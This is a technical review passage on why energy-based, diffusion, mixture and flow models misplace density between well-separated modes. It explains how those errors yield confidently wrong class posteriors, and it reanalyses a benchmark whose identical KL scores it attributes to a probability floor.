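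### Correct weights with a wrong gap

High noise levels can give a model the right mode weights without correcting its energy between the modes at low noise. The network takes the noise level σ as an input, so it can represent a different energy surface at each level. The sampler starts at high noise, where it divides the samples between the modes in the right proportions. By the time it reaches the lowest level, nearly every sample is inside a mode, and the energy between the modes no longer affects where those samples end up.

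Park and Matsumoto compute the class posterior at the lowest noise level. A query at the midpoint therefore relies on a part of the energy surface that the sampler never used and training never reached. In the three-class example, the density of noisy training points at the origin is 0.004 at σ = 1 but only 6 × 10⁻¹¹ at σ = 0.1. Training does reach the gap at higher noise levels, so Park and Matsumoto's statement that there is no signal between the modes is true only at low noise levels. What the network learns at σ = 1 can influence its energy at σ = 0.1 through shared parameters, but nothing in the loss requires it to carry over correctly.

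Zhang and colleagues point out that when training starts with a lot of noise and gradually reduces it, the noise helps early on, but the blindness returns as σ approaches zero. The theorems of Dennehy and colleagues do not contradict this, because they concern only the share of probability in each mode. Applying them to a trained network requires assuming that its scores match those of a mixture with the right modes but possibly the wrong weights, which rules out a spurious dip in energy between the modes.

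### Likelihood training with the model's own samples

Maximum likelihood avoids mode blindness in principle, because it compares log densities and not just their slopes. For an energy model with parameters θ, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

average of ∇θ E over samples from the model − average of ∇θ E over the data

Following this gradient lowers the energy at the data and raises it at the model's samples. These are usually called the positive and negative phases. If the model puts too much probability in a region, its samples appear there more often than the data, and training raises the energy there until the two are equally frequent.

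Training therefore raises the energy only where samples land. With perfect sampling, this corrects any region that holds a noticeable share of the model's probability, such as a bridge between the modes that generates visible samples. The dent at the origin attracts only about one sample in 50 million and raises the KL divergence by about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so even ideal likelihood training would practically never correct it. Yet the dent gives class 1 a posterior probability of 99.99 per cent there.

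Langevin dynamics can need thousands of steps to converge, and each step requires a pass through the network, so many researchers adopted a shortcut introduced by Du and Mordatch. It runs at most 100 steps and makes the gradient term much larger, relative to the noise, than Langevin dynamics calls for. *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models* (Kim and Ye, 2022) shows that this can leave the model with a badly wrong density, because training stops changing the model once samples from the short chains match the data, even if the model's own density doesn't.

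In one experiment, a network was trained on an equal mix of two Gaussians, centered at −0.5 and 0.5, each with standard deviation 0.05. Every sampling chain started at a random point between −1 and 1 and ran for 40 steps. The final samples matched the data almost perfectly. But the learned density had two broad modes of very different heights, and it was higher in much of the empty region than in half of the region with data.

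Poor mixing is part of the explanation. A short chain ends up in whichever mode lies downhill from its starting point. About half of the chains start on each side, so about half of the samples land in each mode even if one is much deeper than the other. This difference in depth has no effect on the samples, so training does not correct it.

The rest comes from the enlarged gradient term. If this term is ρ times too large relative to the noise, the chains sample from a sharpened distribution proportional to exp(−ρE). Training can then settle on a density proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1/ρ, which is too flat. Kim and Ye used a ratio of 10. The barrier at the midpoint would then be about 5 energy units, compared with a true value of about 49, and the density there would be 0.7 per cent of its peak value instead of practically zero.

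A common remedy is to keep old samples in a buffer and restart chains from them. In Kim and Ye's test, this produced essentially the same wrong density because each chain stayed in the mode where it started. When they replaced the chains with a weighted sum over points spread evenly along the line, the model learned the right mass for both modes. Inaccurate sampling therefore caused the error, at least in this small case. The same sum is impractical for images because evenly spread points almost never land near the data in so many dimensions.

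### Contrastive training

Noise-contrastive estimation turns density estimation into a classification task. A network learns to distinguish data from noise whose density is known, and the best possible classifier outputs the log density of the data minus that of the noise. Adding the log density of the noise to this output gives the log density of the data, including its normalising constant.

The choice of noise determines where the network learns. If noise rarely falls near the data, noise and data are so easy to tell apart that a wide range of density estimates classify them almost equally well. If neither falls in the gap between modes, the energy there does not affect the loss. Broad noise would reach the gap in the three-class example, but in hundreds of dimensions it would almost never land between two particular clusters.

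Newer versions compare many intermediate mixtures of data and noise, but Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* that this does not remove the problem. They consider how a model could estimate the difference in log density between two distant points. Methods that compare neighbouring points at the same noise level, including score matching, have to add up small differences along a path that crosses the gap between modes. Methods that compare noise levels at a fixed point can avoid the gap, but the path from clean data to pure noise may cross levels at which that point is very unlikely. Either path can pass through regions with almost no samples, where the estimates are poor.

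Their measurements fit this account. In a one-dimensional test, methods of the first kind had large errors when the data's two modes were far apart, and methods of the second kind did when the modes were far from the noise. In a harder test, they placed a narrow Gaussian around each of 100 images of handwritten digits, in 784 dimensions. They measured the average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better and the exact density would score about −688.

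| Training method | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Denoising score matching | −536 |
| Contrast between neighbouring points | −599 |
| Contrast between noise levels | −607 |
| Yu and colleagues' combined contrast | −681 |
| Dual score matching, an earlier combined method | −684 |

The first three methods all trained on many noise levels, so noise alone was not enough to prevent their errors. This does not necessarily contradict the accurate weights that Dennehy and colleagues obtained, because the two groups measured different things. Dennehy and colleagues counted generated samples, which reach their modes through the high noise levels. Yu and colleagues evaluated the energy directly on clean data, as a user must to compute a class posterior.

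The combined methods do much better because they can change the point and the noise level together. To compare two modes, they can follow a path up to a noise level where the modes overlap and back down, staying where samples are plentiful. Yu and colleagues choose their comparisons to stay in such regions. These comparisons correct the relative heights of the modes, but they go around the gap, so the clean energy there still receives almost no training signal.

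## Why do learned models put probability between modes?

At low noise, training hardly constrains a model in the gap between modes, so its behaviour there depends on how the network extends what it learned elsewhere. Neural networks usually do this smoothly, but the correct score changes abruptly between two well-separated modes, and a sampler following a smoothed score can stop halfway. In work on diffusion models, this error is called mode interpolation. The model generates samples on the line between two modes, where the true density is negligible.

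### The jump between two modes

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which the data come from three equally likely Gaussians on a line, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The point 1.5 lies ten standard deviations from its two nearest modes, and its density is about 2e⁻⁵⁰, or 4 × 10⁻²², of the peak density. Among 100 million samples from the true distribution, the expected number lying more than six standard deviations from every mode is only 0.2. Almost any sample near 1.5 is therefore the model's error.

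If u is the position relative to 1.5, the true score around the midpoint is

score = (0.5 tanh(200u) − u) / 0.0025

The score changes from −150 at u = −0.005, which pulls towards the mode at 1, to +150 at u = 0.005, which pulls towards the mode at 2. Its slope at the midpoint is 39,600, which is 99 times as steep as at the centre of a mode. The energy forms a bowl around each mode, and the two bowls meet in a sharp crest at 1.5. Smoothing the jump in the score also rounds off and lowers this crest.

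Noise makes the jump more gradual. Aithal and colleagues used a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), a network trained to reverse a process that turns data into noise over 1,000 small steps. The values in the table below are calculated directly from their noise schedule.

| Steps of noise added | Scale of the jump in the score | Midpoint density relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
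| 10 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.007 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0 | 0.005 | 4 × 10⁻²² |

The score's jump between modes becomes steep at the same noise levels where training points disappear from the gap. After 20 steps of noise, the network has a gentle curve to learn and plenty of points in the gap to learn it from, but after one step the curve is nearly vertical and the gap has no points. Aithal and colleagues plotted the learned score against the true one and found that the network had smoothed the jumps between modes, mainly within the 20 lowest noise steps.

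### Experiments with a known density

Aithal and colleagues trained their model on 50,000 points and drew 100 million samples from it. Some samples fell between the modes, with fewer at greater distances from them. They then ran the same sampling process with the true score in place of the network, and no samples fell between the modes. Since only the score had changed, the learned score caused the interpolation. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper, and it is possible only because the true density is known.

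In tests with 25,000 to 500,000 training points, larger training sets reduced the leakage. The extra points may have improved the network's estimate of the score at higher noise levels or at the edges of the clusters. They can't have helped by landing in the gap, because even 500,000 points would include, on average, only about 0.001 points beyond six standard deviations. Longer training may also explain the improvement. Every run made 10,000 passes over its data in batches of 10,000, so the network with the largest training set received roughly 20 times as many updates as the one with the smallest.

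The distance between modes also mattered. When Aithal and colleagues moved the third mode from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. This is probably because samples settle into a mode earlier when the gap is wider, even though the final jump in the score is sharper. After 20 steps of noise, the density halfway across the wider gap is only 0.0006 of the peak, compared with 0.27 for the narrower one. Fewer samples are therefore still between the modes when the jump becomes too sharp for the network.

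In a two-dimensional experiment, the network was trained on 100,000 points from 25 Gaussians arranged in a square grid. Its stray samples lay between nearest-neighbour Gaussians, not between diagonal ones. When the grid was rotated into a diamond, the pattern rotated with it, so it was not simply a bias toward the horizontal and vertical axes.

*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric reason for the empty diagonals. For any point, the squared distances to two opposite corners of a rectangle have the same sum as those to the other two. The midpoint of a diagonal is therefore as close to the other two modes as it is to the diagonal pair, so that pair can't dominate the score there.

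A conditional model may lack this protection. In the three-class example, the two modes of class 1 lie on a diagonal of the full dataset, but each is the other's only neighbour within the class. Neither group tested a conditional model on such a layout.

Aithal and colleagues also tried a second type of diffusion model, which still produced stray samples, but far fewer. When they trained each new model on the previous model's samples, the stray samples became training data and multiplied. After 20 rounds, the 25 modes had almost merged into one.

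### From Gaussians to extra fingers

The same paper extends the idea to images, where the evidence is weaker. One dataset has 5,000 small pictures, each divided into three columns. The first column may contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability one half. No training picture contains the same shape twice, but about 5 per cent of the generated pictures do.

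These pictures are certainly errors, because the rule that generated the data excludes them, but it is less certain that interpolation caused them. Averaging a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom gives two faint squares, whereas the model drew two solid ones. Aithal and colleagues therefore argue that the interpolation happens inside the network. They plotted the activity of its middle layer using t-SNE, a method that flattens high-dimensional data into a map. On the map, pictures with two squares appeared between those with a square at the top and those with one at the bottom. But t-SNE distorts distances, so this is weak evidence that they also lie between the two groups in the network. A rival explanation comes from work cited by Ashiq and colleagues, which shows that diffusion models tend to generate parts of an image from local information. This could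 produce a second square without interpolation.

For a more realistic test, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It generated some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. They call the extra fingers "analogous" to the second square, but the true density and modes are unknown for hands, so the learned score can't be compared with the true one. Their detection method, which measures how much a sample's predicted final image fluctuates during generation, also worked on hands, though less well than on the synthetic data. This is consistent with mode interpolation, but other errors could cause the same fluctuations.

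### Smoothing can also be useful

A diffusion model that learned the exact score of its finite, noisy training set would only reproduce its training data, because following that score down to zero noise leads every sample back to a training point. The model needs some error in its score to generate anything new. Chen (2025) starts from this fact in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* and argues that smoothing is the helpful kind of error.

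Chen's simplest example has two training points, at −1 and 1, with added noise of variance t. The exact score jumps at 0. The smoothed version almost matches the exact score outside the two points and for a distance δ inside them, then replaces the jump with a straight line through zero. Two-layer networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, learned almost exactly this shape, and δ shrank as the penalty increased.

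In theory, penalising the weights of such a network amounts to penalising the total curvature of its output, ∫ |f″(x)| dx. Chen considers all functions f whose training loss is below a small number ε. The smoothed score is one of these functions if δ = κ√t for a suitable κ, where √t is the noise's standard deviation. At low noise, its total curvature is also within a factor of 1 + 8√ε of the lowest possible among them. A network penalised for curvature can therefore hardly do better than to flatten the jump, which barely raises the loss because almost no data fall there.

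Chen's formula shows that a smoothed score can put far more density between modes and still have a small training loss. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the midpoint is ten standard deviations from each training point, as in the example of Aithal and colleagues. With κ = 2, the smoothed score then has a training loss of about 0.009, on a scale where an output of zero everywhere has a loss of about 1. But the energy barrier between the two points falls from 49 to 10, which raises the density at the midpoint from 4 × 10⁻²² to 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the peak.

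Chen also solves for the path of every sample under a deterministic sampler. Samples that begin on the flattened stretch spread out and end between the training points, while all others end exactly on a training point. With κ = 2 and a low starting noise level, about 2.3 per cent of samples end between training points, compared with about 0.1 per cent with κ = 3.

Whether these samples are good or bad depends on what the gap represents. In another experiment, Chen placed the training points evenly around a circle. The network's samples fell on nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, forming a polygon that came closer to the circle as the number of points grew. Filling these gaps was correct, because they existed only where the training set had left out parts of the circle. In the data of Aithal and colleagues, the gaps between clusters are real, so filling them is an error. A preference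 for smooth functions leads a network to fill both kinds of gap. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) also notes that some interpolation is desirable, such as when a user wants a combination of attributes that the training images lack.

Chen's proofs cover evenly spaced points on a straight line. The experiments extend to curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions and show the same interpolation without weight decay. Ordinary training may therefore be enough to smooth the score, though the theory for that case is incomplete.

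### A bound on the leaked density

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, try to express the link between smoothness and leakage as an inequality. For an off-data point y, they prove that the model's density p satisfies

p(y) ≥ C exp(−S d − L d²/2)

Here d is the distance from y to the data region, and C is the model's lowest density in that region. S is the largest magnitude of the model's score in and around the region. L is the score's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the score changes between points.

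The proof follows a straight line from the data to y. The score gives the rate at which the log density changes along this line. The score's magnitude is at most S at the start and grows by at most L per unit of distance, so over a distance d the log density can fall by at most S d + L d²/2.

Bhosale and colleagues conclude that a smooth score, with a low L, forces probability into the gap. The inequality doesn't establish this, because it is a lower bound that guarantees only that the density is above zero, not that it is large. The L term is also unnecessary. S already limits the score along the whole line, so the log density can fall by at most S d, which gives a tighter bound.

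The true density in the example of Aithal and colleagues also satisfies the inequality, although it has no leakage. If the data region is every point within 0.1 of a mode, then S is about 193, L is 39,600 and the midpoint is 0.4 from the region. The lower bound on the density at the midpoint is then about e⁻³²⁴⁷ of the peak density. Dropping the L term raises the bound to e⁻⁷⁹, and the true density there is e⁻⁴⁹ of the peak.

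The proof is also limited by its assumption that the learned score is the exact slope of the log density of the generated samples. In a diffusion model, the samples also depend on the scores at every higher noise level and on the sampler.

Smoothness does limit how far the density can fall between modes. The score is zero at each mode and, by symmetry, at the midpoint. If its slope never exceeds L and the modes are a distance D apart, the energy barrier between them can be at most L D²/16. The true barrier of 49 therefore requires a slope of at least 790 somewhere. A network limited to a slope of 400, the slope required inside the modes anyway, could have a barrier of at most 25. That would raise the midpoint density to at least 10⁻¹¹ of the peak, which is a huge relative error but still far too small to see in samples. Samples would appear between the modes only with much heavier smoothing,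 as in Chen's example, or with a sampler that doesn't follow the final density.

The experiments of Bhosale and colleagues are more persuasive than their bound. They used three Gaussians at 1, 1.5 and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.035, and counted samples more than six standard deviations from every mode. Increasing the weight decay flattened the learned score between the modes and produced more samples there. Shrinking the training set had the same effect. Even the standard model at its usual settings produced about 52 such samples per million, compared with about 0.002 under the true density.

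On images of shapes like those of Aithal and colleagues, cutting the training set to a quarter raised the share of invalid images from 29.5 to 89.7 per cent. Weight decay is a cleaner test of smoothing than dataset size because it changes the network but not the data. But it can also make the score less accurate inside the modes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing in the gap. Several proposed corrections, including *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025), sharpen the score, based on the diagnosis that smoothing causes these errors.

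### Errors of the score and errors of the sampler

A generated sample can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the network. *The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling* (2025) lists three sources of error: the learned score, the distribution from which sampling starts, and the numerical steps. Adding more noise before sampling starts reduces the second, and finer steps reduce the third (*Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, 2026), but neither corrects the learned score.

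According to *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026), the score error can come from a network that cannot represent the true score, a finite training set, and optimisation that stops short of the best fit. These errors accumulate from one sampling step to the next.

The effect of errors in the learned score depends on the sampler. A DDPM adds fresh noise at each denoising step. A denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) can use the same trained network but adds no noise, so the starting point determines the final sample. DDIM is popular because it can skip most of the steps. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that both samplers produce the same distribution at every noise level if the score is exact and the steps are fine enough. With a learned score, neither sampler produces the correct distribution.

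Ashiq and colleagues compared the two samplers on a grid of 25 Gaussians, using one trained network and drawing 100,000 samples from each sampler. They counted a sample as an interpolation if it lay more than five standard deviations from every mode but within five standard deviations of a line between two modes. They also recorded which samples entered the middle 70 per cent of such a line during the final part of sampling.

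| | DDIM | DDPM |
|---|---|---|
| All samples that end between modes | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| Samples that enter the middle region late | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Of those that enter, share that end between modes | 73.5% | 10.3% |
| Of the rest, share that end between modes | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The figures in the last row are low partly because the middle region is defined to cover most of the places where an interpolated sample can end. The third row is more informative, because it shows that a DDIM sample that enters the middle region usually stays between the modes, while a DDPM sample usually leaves.

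Their theory explains the difference in two stages. First, when the noise is low enough for two modes to dominate, a DDIM sample moves rapidly towards the line that joins them. Its distance from the line shrinks exponentially, down to a small remainder caused by the other modes. After that, only its position along the line matters. Let ξ be this position, running from 0 at one mode to 1 at the other, and let r(ξ) be the probability that the sample came from the mode at 1. On a suitable time scale, the sample moves at the speed

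dξ/du = r(ξ) − ξ

At the midpoint both terms equal one half, so the sample doesn't move. A small displacement from the midpoint grows at the rate

λ = ℓ²/(4σ²) − 1

where ℓ is the distance between the modes and σ is their current spread, including noise. The midpoint therefore repels samples, but one that starts very close to it needs time to get away. Ashiq and colleagues prove that if a sample starts within ϑ exp(−Λτ) of the midpoint, it is still within ϑ after the remaining time τ. The constant Λ is an upper limit on how fast displacements in this neighbourhood can grow. If the sample arrives late, the process ends before it reaches a mode.

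DDPM's noise moves the sample off the midpoint, and the score then pushes it farther away. The theorem for this case bounds the probability of ending within ϑ of the midpoint by the sum of two terms. The first term, for samples that never leave this neighbourhood, falls exponentially as noise accumulates. The second, for samples that leave and return, falls exponentially as the outward push gets stronger relative to the noise.

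Smoothing makes the trap worse by weakening the midpoint's repulsion. In the calculation above with Chen's score, λ would be 99 for the exact score but only 0.25 for the smoothed one. Ashiq and colleagues show more generally that errors in the score can raise or lower λ. An error that lowers it enough makes it negative, so the midpoint attracts samples instead of repelling them.

They say the trap exists even with the exact score, and they contrast it with the explanation of Aithal and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible. With the exact score, practically no sample is near a midpoint late in the process, and an appendix to their own paper reports an interpolation rate of zero for both samplers. The learned score puts samples in the middle region, and DDIM then fails to move most of them out.

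DDIM produced more interpolations than DDPM however many steps it used, so coarse steps don't explain the difference. Adding a few noisy steps at the end of a DDIM run reduced the interpolations. The evidence on step counts is mixed. Aithal and colleagues found fewer stray samples with more steps, but Bhosale and colleagues found no clear pattern when they generated pictures of chessboards. Between 62 and 70 per cent of the boards from their standard model were invalid, whether it took 50 steps or 250.

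*The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling* shows that noise during sampling corrects errors in the distribution of the samples but also amplifies the error in the score. In the grid experiment, the correction clearly outweighed the amplification. But the network was the same in both cases, so a better sampler does not fix the network's errors between the modes.

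## How does the error become a confident wrong answer about the class?

An energy error that rarely shows up in samples can still determine the class posterior, as the dent at the origin did in the three-class example. In the mode-bridge artifact, training itself produces such an error.

### The network and the benchmark

In Park and Matsumoto's network, all classes share the same weights and differ only in their learned vectors, called prototypes.

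Without the off-data penalty, training minimises the sum

L = L_score + a L_class + b L_proto

where a and b are fixed weights. The terms are the score matching loss, the classification loss and the loss that pushes the prototypes apart. The model that results is the baseline in their experiments, under the name CEBM, for conditional energy-based model.

The main benchmark is a five-dimensional version of the three-class example, with the same cluster width of 0.4 and 30,000 training points. The mode scale is 2.0, so each mode lies 2√5 (about 4.5) from the origin, or 11.2 standard deviations. At the origin, the midpoint between class 1's modes, each class again has a true probability of one third.

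In the true mixture, the energy of class 1 rises by about 62 units from a mode to the midpoint. (The exact value is 5 × 2² / (2 × 0.4²) − log 2, with the log 2 subtracted because both modes contribute at the midpoint.) In the trained model it rises by only 13. The learned energy stops rising at a level that the true energy reaches 5.1 standard deviations from the mode, less than halfway to the midpoint.

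Park and Matsumoto report that the energies of the other two classes are 80 to 128 units higher than that of class 1. The softmax turns a gap of 80 units into a probability ratio of 2 × 10⁻³⁵, and a gap of 128 units into 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶. The posterior at the midpoint is therefore (0.00, 1.00, 0.00), although the true probability of each class is one third.

### The ridge is only part of the error

Park and Matsumoto attribute this certainty to the ridge of low energy between the modes, but their own figures suggest that something else contributes. Restoring the ridge to its correct height would raise the energy of class 1 at the midpoint by 49 units. If the reported gaps apply at the midpoint, as their explanation requires, the other classes would still be 31 to 79 units higher, and class 1 would still have a probability of almost exactly 1.

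The classification loss may explain the rest. At class 1's training points, it lowers the energy of class 1 relative to the other two classes. Class 1 therefore has much lower energy than the others at both ends of the line between its modes. If the energies changed linearly along this line, the energy gap at the midpoint would be the average of the gaps at the two ends.

Even a linear classifier can make this mistake. In the two-dimensional example, the sum of the two coordinates is 4 at class 0's mode, −4 at class 2's mode and 0 at both modes of class 1. A classifier that uses only this sum can separate the training data almost perfectly. But the sum is also 0 at the origin, so the classifier gives the origin the same class probabilities as the centre of a class 1 cluster. If class 1 leads the other classes by 10 units at its modes, its probability at the origin is 99.99 per cent.

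A neural network's energies can curve between the modes, but the training data do little to make that curve accurate. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) notes that networks built from piecewise linear units extrapolate linearly beyond their data. In its test, a four-layer network estimated the ratio of two densities from 1,000 draws of each and made large errors where data were scarce. Park and Matsumoto's network uses a smooth activation that also becomes nearly linear for large inputs.

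The classification loss doesn't limit the size of the gap either. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, explain this with two one-dimensional Gaussians with means m and −m and standard deviation 1. The true log ratio of their densities at x is 2mx. A logistic regression can represent this exactly, but if all the samples from one Gaussian are positive and all those from the other are negative, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the best slope is infinite.

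The chance that n samples from one Gaussian all fall on the correct side is at least 1 − n exp(−m²/2). Neighbouring modes in the two-dimensional example are ten standard deviations apart, so m = 5, and the chance for 10,000 samples is at least 96 per cent. In practice the slope stays finite because training stops, but the data no longer determine its final value.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They found that a classifier can separate two distributions almost perfectly and still estimate their density ratio badly, typically once the KL divergence between them exceeds about 20 nats. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, and so of energy here.) In the two-dimensional example, classes 0 and 1 are 45 to 49 nats apart, depending on the direction in which the KL divergence is measured.

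An experiment to isolate the cause compared a very narrow Gaussian with a broad one, using a model with one adjustable parameter that could represent the correct ratio. A grid search ruled out optimisation problems. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far from the correct value, so the limited sample was enough to cause the error. The error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

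One result suggests that classification alone does not produce the full mode-bridge error. In a two-dimensional version of their benchmark, Park and Matsumoto also trained ordinary classifiers, which have no score-matching term. The classifiers' average KL divergence at the midpoint was between 0.74 and 1.39, compared with 10.3 for the CEBM. But the classifiers and the CEBM also differ in architecture. Park and Matsumoto leave testing each loss term to future work, so it is still unknown how much network smoothness, score matching and classification each contribute to the error.

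### Other density models on the same test

Park and Matsumoto compared the CEBM with a mixture density network and a conditional normalising flow on the five-dimensional benchmark. The mixture density network outputs the weights, centres and widths of three Gaussians for each class. The flow turns Gaussian noise into observations through an invertible network. They trained each model four times from different random seeds and measured the KL divergence from the true posterior at the midpoint.

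| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBM | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.32 |
| Mixture density network | 9.6547 | 1.0182 | 8.6228 | 8.8174 | 7.03 |
| Normalising flow | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.3221 | 17.32 |

The mixture density network's results have a standard deviation of 4.03. On 200 points sampled from the data, the CEBM and the mixture density network both had an average divergence of about 10⁻⁷, so their performance on ordinary data gives no sign of the errors in the table.

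The other two models also fail, even though both have exact normalising constants and are trained by maximum likelihood. Neither needs a classification loss to fix the offsets between classes. An energy model's missing normalising constant therefore can't fully explain the failure.

### Why an explicit mixture fails

A mixture of Gaussians can represent every class in the benchmark exactly, without interpolating between modes. But the midpoint between two modes is so far out in the tails that parts of the mixture with almost no effect on the fit to the data can determine the posterior there.

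Class 1 needs two of its three Gaussians, and each other class needs only one. Suppose one spare Gaussian in class 0 sits on that class's cluster, with 1 per cent of the weight and a width 20 per cent too large. By direct calculation, this lowers the expected log-likelihood of 10,000 training points by about 0.4 in total, too little to detect. But it raises the density of class 0 at the midpoint about 800,000-fold, so class 0 gets a posterior probability of 99.9997 per cent there.

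A spare Gaussian can do more harm if training leaves it near the origin. With a standard deviation of 0.4 and a weight of one in a million, it would lower the log-likelihood of the same training points by about 0.01 but raise the density at the midpoint by a factor of 10²¹.

The posteriors from the four runs fit this account better than they fit a mode bridge:

| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
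| Run 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Run 2 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Run 3 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Run 4 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |

The network never favoured class 1, and in three runs it practically excluded that class, although Park and Matsumoto write that it collapses to one of the three classes depending on its initialisation. A mode bridge would have the opposite effect. The classes with one mode have more spare Gaussians, which may be why the network favoured them, but the published figures do not include the fitted mixtures.

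Errors of either sign are normal for such ratios. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) warns that the log ratio of two class densities "will explode in either direction" when the classes share little support. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty as a region that would determine the ratio but has exponentially small probability under both distributions. The midpoint is such a region for every pair of classes.

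### Why a flow fails

A normalising flow tends to build a bridge between modes because it stretches and compresses a simple base distribution, usually one Gaussian, into the shape of the data. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains that if the base has fewer separate modes than the target, the flow has to put some probability in the empty space between the target's modes.

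*Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (Schölkopf, Stimper and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) shows the result in two dimensions. A flow with a Gaussian base covered all the modes but joined them with thin filaments of density. On a ring of eight modes, replacing the Gaussian base with a mixture of ten Gaussians lowered the KL divergence from 0.090 to 0.060, and a more flexible base lowered it to 0.043.

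Baruah (2025) points out in *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* that the topological argument is slightly too strong for Gaussian clusters. A Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians both have positive density everywhere, so an exact invertible map between them can exist. The difficulty is that this map has to stretch a tiny part of the base distribution across the entire gap.

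In Park and Matsumoto's benchmark, class 1 is a mixture of two Gaussians along the line through its modes and a single Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. Mapping a standard Gaussian onto this mixture one coordinate at a time therefore requires stretching lengths at the midpoint between the modes by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁶.

If a flow reaches a stretch of only 6 × 10¹⁴, its density for class 1 at the midpoint is 10¹² times too high. A flow can learn the classes with one mode almost exactly, because they need only a shift and a uniform scaling. Class 1 then has practically all the posterior probability at the midpoint. Any realistic flow would fall far short of the required stretch, which may explain why all four runs scored the same.

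Park and Matsumoto used a three-layer masked autoregressive flow (MAF), which shifts and scales each coordinate by amounts that depend on the coordinates before it. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) reports better results for this and other types of flow after loosening the requirement that the flow be a single invertible map. A larger network might also stretch more sharply, but maximum likelihood creates little pressure to do so. Baruah explains that maximum likelihood penalises a model heavily for assigning too little probability where the target has some, but only weakly for placing extra probability between the modes.

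### The number 17.3221

It is surprising that networks with different random starting weights gave four results that match to four decimal places. Park and Matsumoto conclude that the CEBM is "deterministically wrong" and that the failure is structural. Judging by the number itself, the results may agree for a different reason.

Programs that compute a KL divergence often replace very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Suppose the minimum is 10⁻¹². If a model gives one of K classes a probability of 1 and all the others fall below the minimum, the divergence from a uniform truth is

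KL = ((K − 1) / K) × log(10¹²) − log K

For three classes this is exactly 17.3221. For five classes it is 20.50, which is also the highest value Park and Matsumoto report for five classes, in two runs. This floor is an inference from their tables, but two such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

With such a floor, every posterior in which class 1 leads both other classes by at least 27.6 energy units gets the same score. Gaps of 30 units and of 300 units are indistinguishable. The gaps of 80 and 128 units that Park and Matsumoto report would give

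(80 + 128) / 3 − log 3 ≈ 68

The identical scores therefore show that the CEBM was extremely confident in every run, but not that it learned similar energies each time.

The floor also affects the mixture density network. With class 1 at 10⁻¹² and the other probabilities as reported, the divergence is 9.65, 8.62 and 8.82 for the first, third and fourth runs, which matches the published scores to within 0.01. The mean of 7.03 is therefore mostly an average of clipped values. The network's advantage over the CEBM reflects how many classes reached the floor. Two classes did in every CEBM run, compared with a single class in three of the network's runs. A floor of 10⁻²⁰ would have raised all the clipped scores even with the same models.

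The flow's score of 17.3221 does not show which class the flow favours, because certainty in class 0 would give the same score. Park and Matsumoto state that the flow reaches the same posterior as the CEBM, which is consistent with the filaments that other researchers have seen in flows.

Park and Matsumoto also trained the CEBM with different numbers of dimensions and mode scales. Each entry below lists the midpoint KL of the separate runs for three classes.

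| Dimensions | Mode scale 1.0 | Mode scale 1.5 | Mode scale 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44, 0.83, 2.90 | 0.66, 7.01 | 2.75, 13.89 |
| 5 | 12.95, 5.80 | 16.82, 17.32 | 17.32, 17.32 |
| 10 | 16.05, 17.32 | 17.32, 17.32 | 17.32, 17.32 |

Eight of the 19 runs are at the ceiling. Among the other 11, the divergence varies widely with the random seed. In two dimensions it ranges from 0.66 to 13.89, and the two runs at mode scale 2.0 differ by a factor of five. Even in five dimensions, the two runs at mode scale 1.0 had divergences of 12.95 and 5.80. If class 1 is the favoured class in both cases, a divergence of 2.75 corresponds to an average lead of about 5.8 energy units for class 1, and a divergence of 13.89 to about 22.5 units.

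These runs suggest that the CEBM usually errs in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the seed, and that the five-dimensional benchmark pushes even the milder cases past the floor. The table has only two or three runs per setting, too few to show how often a mild case occurs.

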